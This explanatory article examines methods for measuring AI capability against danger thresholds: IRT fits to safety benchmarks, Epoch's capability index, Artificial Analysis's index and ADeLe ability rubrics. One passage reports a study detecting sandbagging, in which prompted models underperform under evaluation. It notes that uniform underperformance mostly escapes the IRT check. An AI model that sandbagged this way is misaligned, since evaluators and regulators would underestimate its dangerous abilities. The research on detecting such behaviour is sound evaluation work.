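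Choosing questions adaptively can greatly reduce the number needed to rank models. On AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 harmful requests, Spagliardi and colleagues needed only 6 adaptively chosen questions to rank ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a correlation of 0.91. On SafetyBench, however, even 3,000 adaptively chosen questions didn't reach a correlation of 0.90, while about 556 random ones did. On HarmBench, random choice did as well as adaptive choice. Much of the saving seems to come from redundancy in the benchmarks, which would let a small sample rank models well however the tester picked it.

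Agents that work through long tasks are much more expensive to test than chatbots, so adaptive choice could matter more for them. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) extends IRT to long coding tasks and evaluates new agents on a small, adaptively chosen subset. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tries to estimate how hard a task is before any agent attempts it, which would help with the calibration problem. Its training targets come from fitting a model with equal slopes to an incomplete table of agents' results on tasks. Given one success and one failure from that table, the fitted model assigns the success the higher probability about 94% of the time. That is a good fit, but it describes results already in the table and doesn't show how well the model would forecast new ones.

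These savings all concern ranking models or estimating their scores. Enforcing a danger threshold only requires knowing which side of it a model is on, and the most useful questions for that are usually those whose difficulty is near the threshold. A benchmark with few such questions can't reliably show which side a model is on, however many other questions it has.

### Safe behaviour is not dangerous ability

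In a larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) put 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks to as many as 192 chat models, once each, and scored each answer by the benchmark's own method. They removed questions that all models answered alike, which left 5,067. They call their study the largest analysis of its kind.

In these fits, a "correct" answer is usually a refusal of a harmful request, or in some benchmarks a truthful reply or a helpful answer to a harmless request. So the fitted ability measures a model's tendency to give such answers. A model could score very high on refusal and still be able to explain exactly how to make a weapon. These studies help show whether IRT works on AI models, but their scales can't provide a threshold for dangerous ability.

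A single score can also be misleading. Among 134 models with complete data, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in scores across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on the refusal benchmarks had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on the benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. In a plain average of all eight, these opposing scores would partly cancel out, and the average could also reward a model for refusing nearly everything.

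Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for sandbagging, which here means behaving differently under test than in ordinary use. They told models in a prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. IRT predicts which questions a model of a given ability should pass, so it can flag a model that passes hard questions but fails easy ones. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 90% of runs in which models changed their behaviour in only one category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase set off the change. It caught only 35% of runs in which models changed their behaviour on every question, because a uniform change looks much like a difference in ability.

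Comparing the score with the model's past results caught 84% of those uniform cases. But a new model has no past results, and danger thresholds mostly concern new models. A new model that underperformed evenly on a test of dangerous ability would look weaker than it is. The experiment also used prompts to induce the behaviour and didn't train models to evade the check. Such training would probably make them harder to catch.

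### Fits closer to dangerous ability

Fits to individual questions about dangerous ability seem to be rarer. Spagliardi and colleagues used six benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They counted a wrong answer as safe, so the fitted "safety" measures ignorance of hazardous biology. Reversing its sign would give a scale of dangerous knowledge. An adaptive test of 78 questions ranked held-out models much as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.90.

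This is encouraging, but the scale is weak. Only 29 models took the test, and ten were held out, leaving 19 from which to estimate more than 2,500 numbers, a difficulty and a slope for each question. The formula also assumes that a model with low enough ability almost never answers correctly, but on a multiple-choice test it can guess. For general capability benchmarks, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* adds a third number for each question, the minimum chance of a correct answer. More models would be cheap to add, since running all 29 on this benchmark and SafetyBench cost about $100. Even a well-fitted scale would measure knowledge, though, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how far that can be from the ability to make a virus.

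*CWE-bench* (2026) comes closer to current models and practical work. Eleven agents attempted each of its 250 defensive security tasks four times. Because the fit gives every task the same slope and every agent tried every task equally often, estimated ability ranks the agents in the same order as their plain success rates. IRT adds a single scale for both tasks and agents. The top group, which includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, has a 77% chance of solving the task of median difficulty, and the bottom group has a 42% chance. The gap is about 1.5 units on that scale, or roughly 270 Elo points.

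The fit predicts that the strongest agent would fail 66 of the tasks more often than not, so the benchmark is some way from saturation. The 95% interval for that figure is 48 to 78, partly because results from only a few agents can't give a precise difficulty for the hardest tasks. A task that no agent has solved has the perfect-score problem in reverse, because its best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Its place on the scale depends on an added assumption until some agent solves it. The tasks are defensive, so the results don't measure how well an agent would attack, but the same method could be used on offensive tasks.

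### Do the assumptions hold?

IRT in this form assumes that all the answers depend on a single ability. This is clearly false for the safety data. It is more plausible for general capability, where, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note, scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. Even so, two models with the same average can have quite different strengths. A general scale could rate a model as middling even if it was unusually good at virology, which is the kind of strength that a threshold for biological weapons concerns. Versions of IRT with several abilities exist, but fitting them requires more models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports that an earlier method, which estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 models, fitted badly on every dataset tested.

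A further assumption is that once a model's ability is known, its answer to one question gives no information about its answer to another. Near-duplicate questions violate this assumption, as do several questions about one passage. The ability estimate may still be about right, but its standard error will be too small. If a test of 45 questions consists of 15 questions in three versions each, the true standard error is nearer 0.5 than 0.3. The steps of an attack on a cyber range violate the assumption completely, because a model that fails one step may never reach the next. Treating the 32 steps of The Last Ones as 32 questions would therefore be a mistake, although the whole range could count as one difficult question.

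The weakest assumption in practice is that there are enough models and that they differ enough. Human exams often have thousands of candidates, while a study of AI models may have tens or hundreds. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their models into two halves, fitting each separately, and checking the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half against the other. These questions kept only 38% of their apparent slope on HarmBench and 28% on another benchmark, so they had looked informative mostly by chance. Adding a prior that discourages extreme slopes raised the figures to 76% and 68%, which greatly reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it.

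The data may not justify a separate slope for each question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal slopes on all eight benchmarks using likelihood tests, but equal slopes scored better on seven under a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily. They attribute the disagreement to the size of the penalty, and the fitted slopes do vary about tenfold within each benchmark. Equal slopes may still be safer for a threshold based on a few dozen models, because there are fewer numbers to get wrong and the result is easier to explain.

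Counting models also overstates the number of independent test-takers. Of the 192 models, 36 were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and others, such as DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama and Qwen, descend from another company's model. Two entries appeared to be the same model under different names. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so a question can look very informative when it mainly separates one family from the rest. Larger tables exist, including one in Truong and Koyejo's textbook with 4,416 models and 21,176 questions, but that one covers open models submitted to a public leaderboard between 2022 and 2025, many of which are probably variants of a few originals.

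The shortage of models is worst at the level of ability where a danger threshold is likely to be. Usually only the newest models approach that level, so few can help to calibrate questions there. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes getting more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to each possible answer, not just whether its answer was right. But some companies don't reveal those probabilities, and multi-step tasks have no fixed list of answers to assign them to. Another option is to fit whole benchmarks instead of single questions, which leaves far fewer difficulties and slopes to estimate from the same few models.

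## Combining benchmarks into a capability index

Whole-benchmark scores are also much easier to get than answers to single questions, because testers publish overall scores for most models but often not which questions each model got right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used such scores to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on this method and gives each model a single number. Google DeepMind paid for the paper and two of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch owns the index outright, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

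### From benchmark scores to one scale

The table now has a column for each benchmark, and each cell holds a percentage. Ho and colleagues use IRT's logistic curve to predict a model's score on a benchmark instead of its chance of answering one question correctly. A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. Scores climb slowly if the tasks range from easy to very hard, but rise sharply if they are all about equally hard and models reach that level.

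The data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, about a fifth, have a score. The gaps matter little as long as the benchmarks have enough models in common. Suppose some models were tested on benchmarks A and B, and others on B and C. The results on B then help show how hard A is compared with C, even if no model was tested on both. A chain of such overlaps lets the method compare models released years apart, which no single benchmark can do. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

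They fitted the curves by least squares, which minimizes the total squared gap between predicted and actual scores, and added a penalty that discourages extreme values. Once the zero point and unit are fixed, 253 numbers remain to estimate, with about five scores for each. That isn't many, but each score is usually an average over many questions, so it carries more information than a single right or wrong answer.

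Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit uses no release dates or training compute data, so it does not force capability to rise steadily over time. The rate also depends little on which benchmarks are included. When the team repeated the fit 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time, the median rate was 0.54 and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

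They still warn that the fit is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, which probably lean towards maths and reasoning. The fit treats each benchmark as one column however many questions it has, so splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Few models do well on new benchmarks yet, so the fit has little information about how difficult they are and probably overestimates it. These benchmarks also matter most for placing the newest models.

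### What one point means

A capability of 2.65 means nothing to most readers, so Epoch rescales the results. It fixes two anchor models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If $C$ is a model's fitted capability, then

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between a model from June 2024 and one from August 2025. Ho and colleagues score these two models at 1.81 and 2.65 on their own scale, so one ECI point is about 0.042 of their units. They score o3 at 2.51, which converts to an ECI of 146.7. Epoch's September 2026 table lists it at 147.1. The trend of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues report converts to about 13 ECI points a year.

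Epoch calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" in its *FAQ* and recommends comparing models instead. But a benchmark's curve can convert an ECI value into an expected score on that benchmark. Epoch's example uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
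|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the shape of the curve. A logistic curve with slope $a$ reaches 20% at $1.39/a$ points below the difficulty and 80% at the same distance above it, so rising from 20% to 80% takes $2.77/a$ points. At 14 points a year, roughly the current pace, the best models would need two and a half years to make that gain on WeirdML and about 11 months on ARC-AGI.

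ARC-AGI therefore saturates sooner, but until then it measures capability more precisely. When a model's capability is near a benchmark's difficulty, one ECI point corresponds to about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and only 2 on WeirdML. If luck or a better prompt raised a model's score by 10 percentage points, its estimated capability would rise by 2 ECI points if the benchmark were ARC-AGI and by 5 if it were WeirdML.

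### How Epoch fits the index now

The index combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a model's ECI is the mean of its range, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The prior for capability is wide and flat so that, unlike a bell-curve prior, it doesn't pull a strong model's estimate towards the average.

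Epoch doesn't date the change, but it probably came between September and December 2026. An Epoch analysis of data from 1 September still calculated its intervals from 500 bootstrap samples, which are repeated fits to randomly resampled data. By 1 December the methodology page described the Bayesian fit. Earlier, by March 2026, Epoch had stopped scoring a model's configurations separately and started using the model's best result across all settings, according to AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*.

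The new fit also treats noise differently. Least squares counts a miss of five percentage points the same whether the predicted score was 50% or 98%. Epoch now assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1, and that their spread shrinks towards either end:

$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise level, which the fit estimates. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A noisier benchmark gets a larger $\sigma_b$ and has less influence on the models' scores.

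To qualify for the index, a model needs at least four normalised benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, but once it qualifies, all its scores count. In June the stated minimum was just four benchmark results. The stricter rule makes sense because extreme scores are a poor guide to capability, as they are in IRT. On ARC-AGI's curve, for example, 99% corresponds to an ECI of about 167 and 99.9% to about 178. However, a model that scored above 90% on nearly everything, which is the kind a danger threshold is meant to catch, would have no ECI until testers ran it on harder benchmarks.

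### The latest values

These are some of the values in Epoch AI's September analysis, which used the older intervals:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
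| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. That is slightly above the 165.3 that Epoch's trend line, fitted to earlier models, gives for its release date, but well within the 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. The top score rose 17 points from GPT-5 to Astra in just under 13 months, or about 16 a year.

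Newer models are at the top of the ECI. Zvi reported in *AI #195* in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. The September trend line predicts a top score of about 168 for mid-November (90% range 164.5 to 174).

The intervals tend to widen with distance from the anchors. GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, has an interval 2.3 points wide. Claude Fable 5's is 6.4 points wide, equivalent to more than five months of progress at the current rate. The new models share part of this uncertainty, because an error in the fitted gap between the two anchors would stretch or shrink every score above 150 together. Comparisons between two new models may therefore be more precise than their intervals suggest. The shared error does not cancel in the same way when a score is compared with a fixed threshold, and a danger threshold is likely to be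 well above 150.

Scores also change after publication. GPT-5.5 Pro first appeared at 159, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*. ProPakistani reported 160 in June, and by 1 September the score was 161.7. Claude Fable 5 rose from 161 to 162.5 over the summer. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0, in the table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, to 153.1 in September. Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results for other models can shift a model's score even when nobody has retested it.

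These revisions are small compared with the intervals, so a forecaster could ignore them, but they would matter to a regulator who set a threshold at 160. GPT-5.5 Pro would have been below 160 when its score first came out, at 160 in June and above 160 by September. The regulator would have to specify which edition of the index counts and whether a later revision can reopen a decision.

### An index that averages chosen tests

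The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is instead a weighted average of scores on tests that the company picks. In version 4.0, from January 2026, agents, programming, scientific reasoning and a general category each counted for a quarter of the score. The company says it runs all the tests itself in a standard way, as The Decoder reports in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*.

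This has advantages over the ECI, which combines Epoch's own results with scores from public leaderboards and developers, often obtained with different harnesses. Developers may publish only their best scores. Epoch counters this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. The weights in an average are also easy to see and dispute, whereas a benchmark's influence in the ECI depends on its fitted slope and noise and on the other benchmarks in the set. Epoch publishes the code, but few officials could use it to work out why one benchmark matters more than another.

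An average doesn't account for difficulty. Once models have nearly mastered a test, Artificial Analysis replaces it with a harder one, and scores fall. Version 4.0 replaced three old tests, and the top score dropped from 73 in the previous version to 50. A modest increase in difficulty alone can cause a drop of this size. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 73% if the benchmark's difficulty is 140, but only 50% if it is 150. An average would show a loss of 23 points, while the model's ECI would stay at 150 because its calculation accounts for the harder benchmark.

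It happened again in September 2026, when the index moved to version 4.3. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the new ones:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

A fixed threshold of 60 would have put all three models over the limit on version 4.1.1 but no model over it on version 4.3, where the highest score was 53. If scores above the threshold required tighter security, a company could have dropped the extra security even though its models were as dangerous as before.

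Lowering the threshold to match wouldn't solve the problem, because some models' scores fell more than others. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3 points on the old version and by 6 on the new one, while Claude Fable 5.1's lead over Astra disappeared. Different test settings may explain some of this, but scores on a new set of tests also depend on different strengths. If the regulator converted the old threshold of 60 using Astra's fall, the new one would be about 52; using GPT-5.6 Sol's fall, it would be about 46. GPT-5.6 Sol's new score is between the two, so the choice of conversion would decide whether the rule applied to that model.

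The changes also obscure progress. The index had reached version 5.0.1 by late November, as Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 led that month with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Its predecessor had scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1, so someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that Anthropic's models had stopped improving.

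A regulator could name the index version in the rule, for example "60 on version 4.1.1". The number would then keep its meaning, but someone would have to keep running the old tests, which would saturate and might leak into training data. The rule would also need to specify the model's reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis's page on GPT-6 Astra later listed scores of 57 at maximum effort and 43 at low effort, a bigger difference than the one between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3.

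### How far anchor models protect a threshold

Anchor models keep the meaning of an ECI threshold mostly stable when the benchmarks change. If Epoch replaced half its benchmarks with harder ones, GPT-5 would still score 150 by definition. Other models' scores should also stay roughly the same, because the fit would assign higher difficulties to the new benchmarks. A threshold of 170 would still be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The September trend line reaches 170 around the start of 2027.

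New benchmarks can be placed on the same scale as old ones only if enough models have been run on both. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, help little when the new benchmark is hard. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.21, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should score less than 0.1% and GPT-5 about 4%. Scores this low give little information about how far the benchmark is from either anchor. Models released between GPT-5 and the current leaders therefore have to link the new benchmarks to the old ones, and errors can build up across those links. If companies withdraw the anchor models from service, outsiders won't be able to run them on new benchmarks at all.

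Other models' scores can still change when the two anchors are fixed. If Epoch added many coding benchmarks, models that are unusually good at coding would probably rise relative to both anchors, and some might cross a threshold without having changed. A new fitting method could have the same effect. Epoch also warns that it may revisit the anchors. That should cause the least trouble because the rescaling is linear, so anyone who knows the new anchors' scores on the old scale could convert a threshold exactly. Such a conversion is impossible between versions of Artificial Analysis's index.

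Even a stable general index can miss a dangerous speciality, and Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get a low ECI. Ho and colleagues' list of benchmarks includes tests of creative writing and of recognising a country from a picture, but only one test of hacking, Cybench. Epoch also publishes indices for software engineering and maths, and someone could build one for cyberattacks in the same way if enough models had taken enough suitable tests. To choose those tests, its builders would first need to know what abilities an attack requires.

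## Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is a method for identifying the abilities a task requires before any model attempts it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a preprint that *Nature* published in revised form in April 2026. A rater judges how much of each ability a question demands. Testers then plot a model's success against those demands, read off its level on each ability, and compare those levels with what a new task needs.

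### Eighteen rubrics and a machine rater

The method uses 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover general mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder than one sum, though the arithmetic is no more advanced. A nineteenth number, from 0 to 100, records how likely a guess is to fail.

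Every level has a description and three examples. Here, in shortened form, is the rubric for judging the limits of one's own knowledge:

| Level | Effort needed to tell whether one knows the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Name Taylor Swift's maternal grandmother |
| 1 | Minimal | Say exactly how many hairs Barack Obama had on a given morning |
| 2 | Some | Decide which simple logarithms need a calculator |
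| 3 | Moderate | Solve an easy Sudoku, keeping track of which entries are certain |
| 4 | Significant | Separate the diagnoses one can rule out from those that need tests, given fever, fatigue and joint pain |
| 5+ | Extreme | Estimate the chance of winning a poker hand against five familiar opponents |

Most people couldn't answer the example for level 0, but they would know that immediately. It belongs at level 0 because this rubric rates only how hard it is to tell whether you can answer a question.

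Zhou and colleagues rated each of 16,108 questions on 18 rubrics, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Their human raters took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one rubric, so rating everything by hand would have taken about 2,900 to 5,800 hours. They used GPT-4o instead. For each rating, the model received one rubric and one question, reasoned step by step, and ended with a whole number from 0 to 5.

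Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings on 900 questions, 50 for each rubric. Three of them rated each question separately, and the group then met to settle the larger disagreements. Before the meeting, agreement among the humans averaged 0.83, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would give. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86 and was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences. Researchers conventionally treat 0.7 as good, but on a six-level scale even 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of about one level between the two ratings. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over thousands of questions, so they have little effect on a model's profile. They matter more when someone rates a single task, such as one step of a threat scenario.

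GPT-4o also helped to screen the questions and mark the answers, and it was one of the models under test. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), who use the same approach in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, acknowledge that this could be circular, but reply that the rater only applies a rubric containing the judgement of human experts. The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives a more convincing answer. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, whose agreement with the humans was 0.83, and GPT-4o's successes were still easier to predict than any other model's. GPT-4o therefore wasn't predictable merely because it had rated the questions itself. The two raters could still make the same errors, and a rater that put every question half a level too low would lower every model's estimated abilities by about the same amount.

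### From answers to an ability profile

The questions come from 20 benchmarks that cover 63 tasks, including law-school entrance exams, olympiad maths, chemistry and medical calculations. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on them. The weakest, OpenAI's old Babbage model, answered 10% of the questions correctly, and the strongest, o1, answered 84% correctly.

To measure one ability at level $\ell$, they kept only the questions rated exactly $\ell$ on that ability and no higher than $\ell$ on any other. Otherwise a model might fail an easy chemistry question because of the hard maths in it, and the failure would count against its chemistry. They then plotted the share of correct answers at each level and fitted a falling logistic curve:

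$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s(x - m)}}$$

Here $x$ is the demand level, $s$ is the slope, and $m$ is the level at which the model should succeed half the time. The ability level is usually described as $m$, but its exact definition is the area under the curve from zero upwards, which works out as

$$\text{ability} = \int_0^\infty p(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{s}\ln\left(1 + e^{sm}\right)$$

For a capable model, the area and $m$ are almost equal. If $m$ is 4.3 and the slope is 1, the area is 4.31. They differ for weak models: one with the same slope and an $m$ of −1 would fail most questions even at level 0, but its ability, measured as the area, would be 0.31. The area can't be negative, which suits a scale on which zero is meant to be no ability.

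Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. This estimate is based on 3,785 questions, 62% of which the model answered correctly. If the testers added hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions, its overall accuracy would fall below 40%. But its ability, like an IRT score, would stay the same, because its success rate at each level would not change.

A model with an ability of 4.3 can still answer some harder questions. With a slope of 1, it would get about a third of level-5 questions right, and an attacker might be able to try several times. Anyone using the profile as a safety limit would need to decide what success rate counts as dangerous, because the profile uses 50%.

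The profiles show differences that an overall average hides. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at social reasoning. However, only about 300 questions seriously tested social reasoning. The same ratings can also describe what a benchmark demands. A civil-service exam meant to test logical reasoning also demanded a good deal of several other abilities, and three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Testers could use these ratings to check whether a benchmark has enough questions near a danger threshold before they rely on it.

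### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues also trained a predictor for each model, which uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. The predictor is a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

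They tested the predictor in three ways. For familiar tasks, it was trained on other questions from the same tasks. For new tasks, they held whole tasks out of training, and for new benchmarks, whole benchmarks. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones. The first row and the last three are from the *Nature* version, and the two text-based baselines are from the preprint.

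| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Question text, as averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Six of the 19 ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

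On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model, but they require far less computation. Training took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for fine-tuning. The ratings do better on unfamiliar questions. Their probabilities are also closer to the truth, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

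The last row, in which GPT-4o rated how difficult each question seemed, poses the biggest problem for ADeLe. The 19 ratings beat that single rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks, so most of what they capture on unfamiliar material seems to be general difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe their lead over such alternatives as large, which is fair for familiar tasks. But a test for dangerous capability is more like a new benchmark, since real attacks look little like exam questions.

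Six of the 19 ratings also do almost as well there as the full set, so a shorter profile might be enough for officials. Zhou and colleagues advise against dropping the others, because the most useful ratings differ between model families and probably between benchmarks.

Predictions were least accurate for o1, the strongest model in the study, on new benchmarks, where a danger threshold would most depend on them. In the preprint, the accuracy of predictions for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, a reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover. Both explanations are plausible, and a better set of questions would test them.

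### Explaining a failure

The preprint illustrates the method with a model whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has enough of the first, third and fourth abilities. It is two levels short on the second, so the method predicts that it will fail for lack of that ability. A developer could also ask what would happen if the second ability rose to 4, or if the task demanded less of it.

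The ability profile is much more informative than an index score, but the random forest doesn't use it. The forest learns directly from a model's past answers which combinations of demands the model tends to fail on, so its accuracy supports the ratings but is little evidence for the profile. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula that does use the profile. It converts the gap between each ability and demand into a chance of success, using IRT's curve with a slope of 1, and then takes a kind of average of these chances and the chance of a lucky guess. At its best, the formula scored 0.757 on the battery, against 0.838 for the random forest on familiar tasks. Its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 1 for the forest. An official who reads the profile is therefore using a weaker predictor than the headline results suggest.

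The formula also casts doubt on the worked example. Leaving out guesses, the chances for the four abilities are:

| Ability | Model's level | Task's demand | Chance from this ability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 88% |

If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the model has a 12% chance and the prediction of failure is sound. A geometric mean of the chances (the fourth root of their product) gives 52%, and the type of average that predicted best in the supplement gives 57%. With all 18 abilities, a single shortfall has even less effect. If a model were two levels short on one and had two levels to spare on the other 17, the geometric mean would be 79%, only 9 points lower than with no shortfall.

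One ability can sometimes make up for another, as when someone who can't see a friend's face recognises the voice. But a model can't use logic to work out a password it doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues measure abilities without assuming whether one can make up for another. The formula's results don't settle the matter either, because averages can work well on exam questions for other reasons. Which assumption a regulator makes matters a great deal for safety. A regulator who assumed that a model's weakest ability limits its performance would clear any model with one serious weakness, even if the model could get round it, as chess programs made up for poor judgement with search.

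### A profile that needs no other models

ADeLe rates a question's difficulty with a rubric, whereas IRT estimates it from the results of whichever models took the test. A model's ADeLe abilities therefore come from its own answers alone, so new results for other models couldn't push it across a threshold, though they can on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Unlike IRT, the method also doesn't need many models, which are scarce at the frontier. It can profile a single new model from 16,108 answers, and a smaller set of 6,179 questions, with most near-duplicates removed, gave nearly the same profiles. A rater can also give a level to a question that no model has attempted, which ordinary IRT can't do. This is useful when the tasks of most concern are too expensive or dangerous to run many times.

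Zhou and colleagues go further and call the scale absolute, which is too strong because the profile still depends on the questions. If nearly all the level-4 biology questions in a battery also need level-4 logic, a model with strong biology knowledge but weak reasoning will get a low biology score. Adding biology questions that need less logic would raise that score. They acknowledge in the supplement that the measured abilities depend on how demands are combined in the battery.

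They also depend on the rater. A regulator would have to name a particular version of the rater and make sure it stayed available, much as the Epoch index relies on its anchor models. That would be easier with DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, than with GPT-4o, which OpenAI could withdraw.

### Where the levels get their meaning

An ADeLe profile uses no human test results, but the abilities it covers come partly from a century of research on human intelligence, combined with work on animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues dropped some human abilities, such as working memory and processing speed, because they reveal little about machines. A list of abilities drawn partly from psychology can still be useful for measuring a machine, provided that the abilities predict what the machine does.

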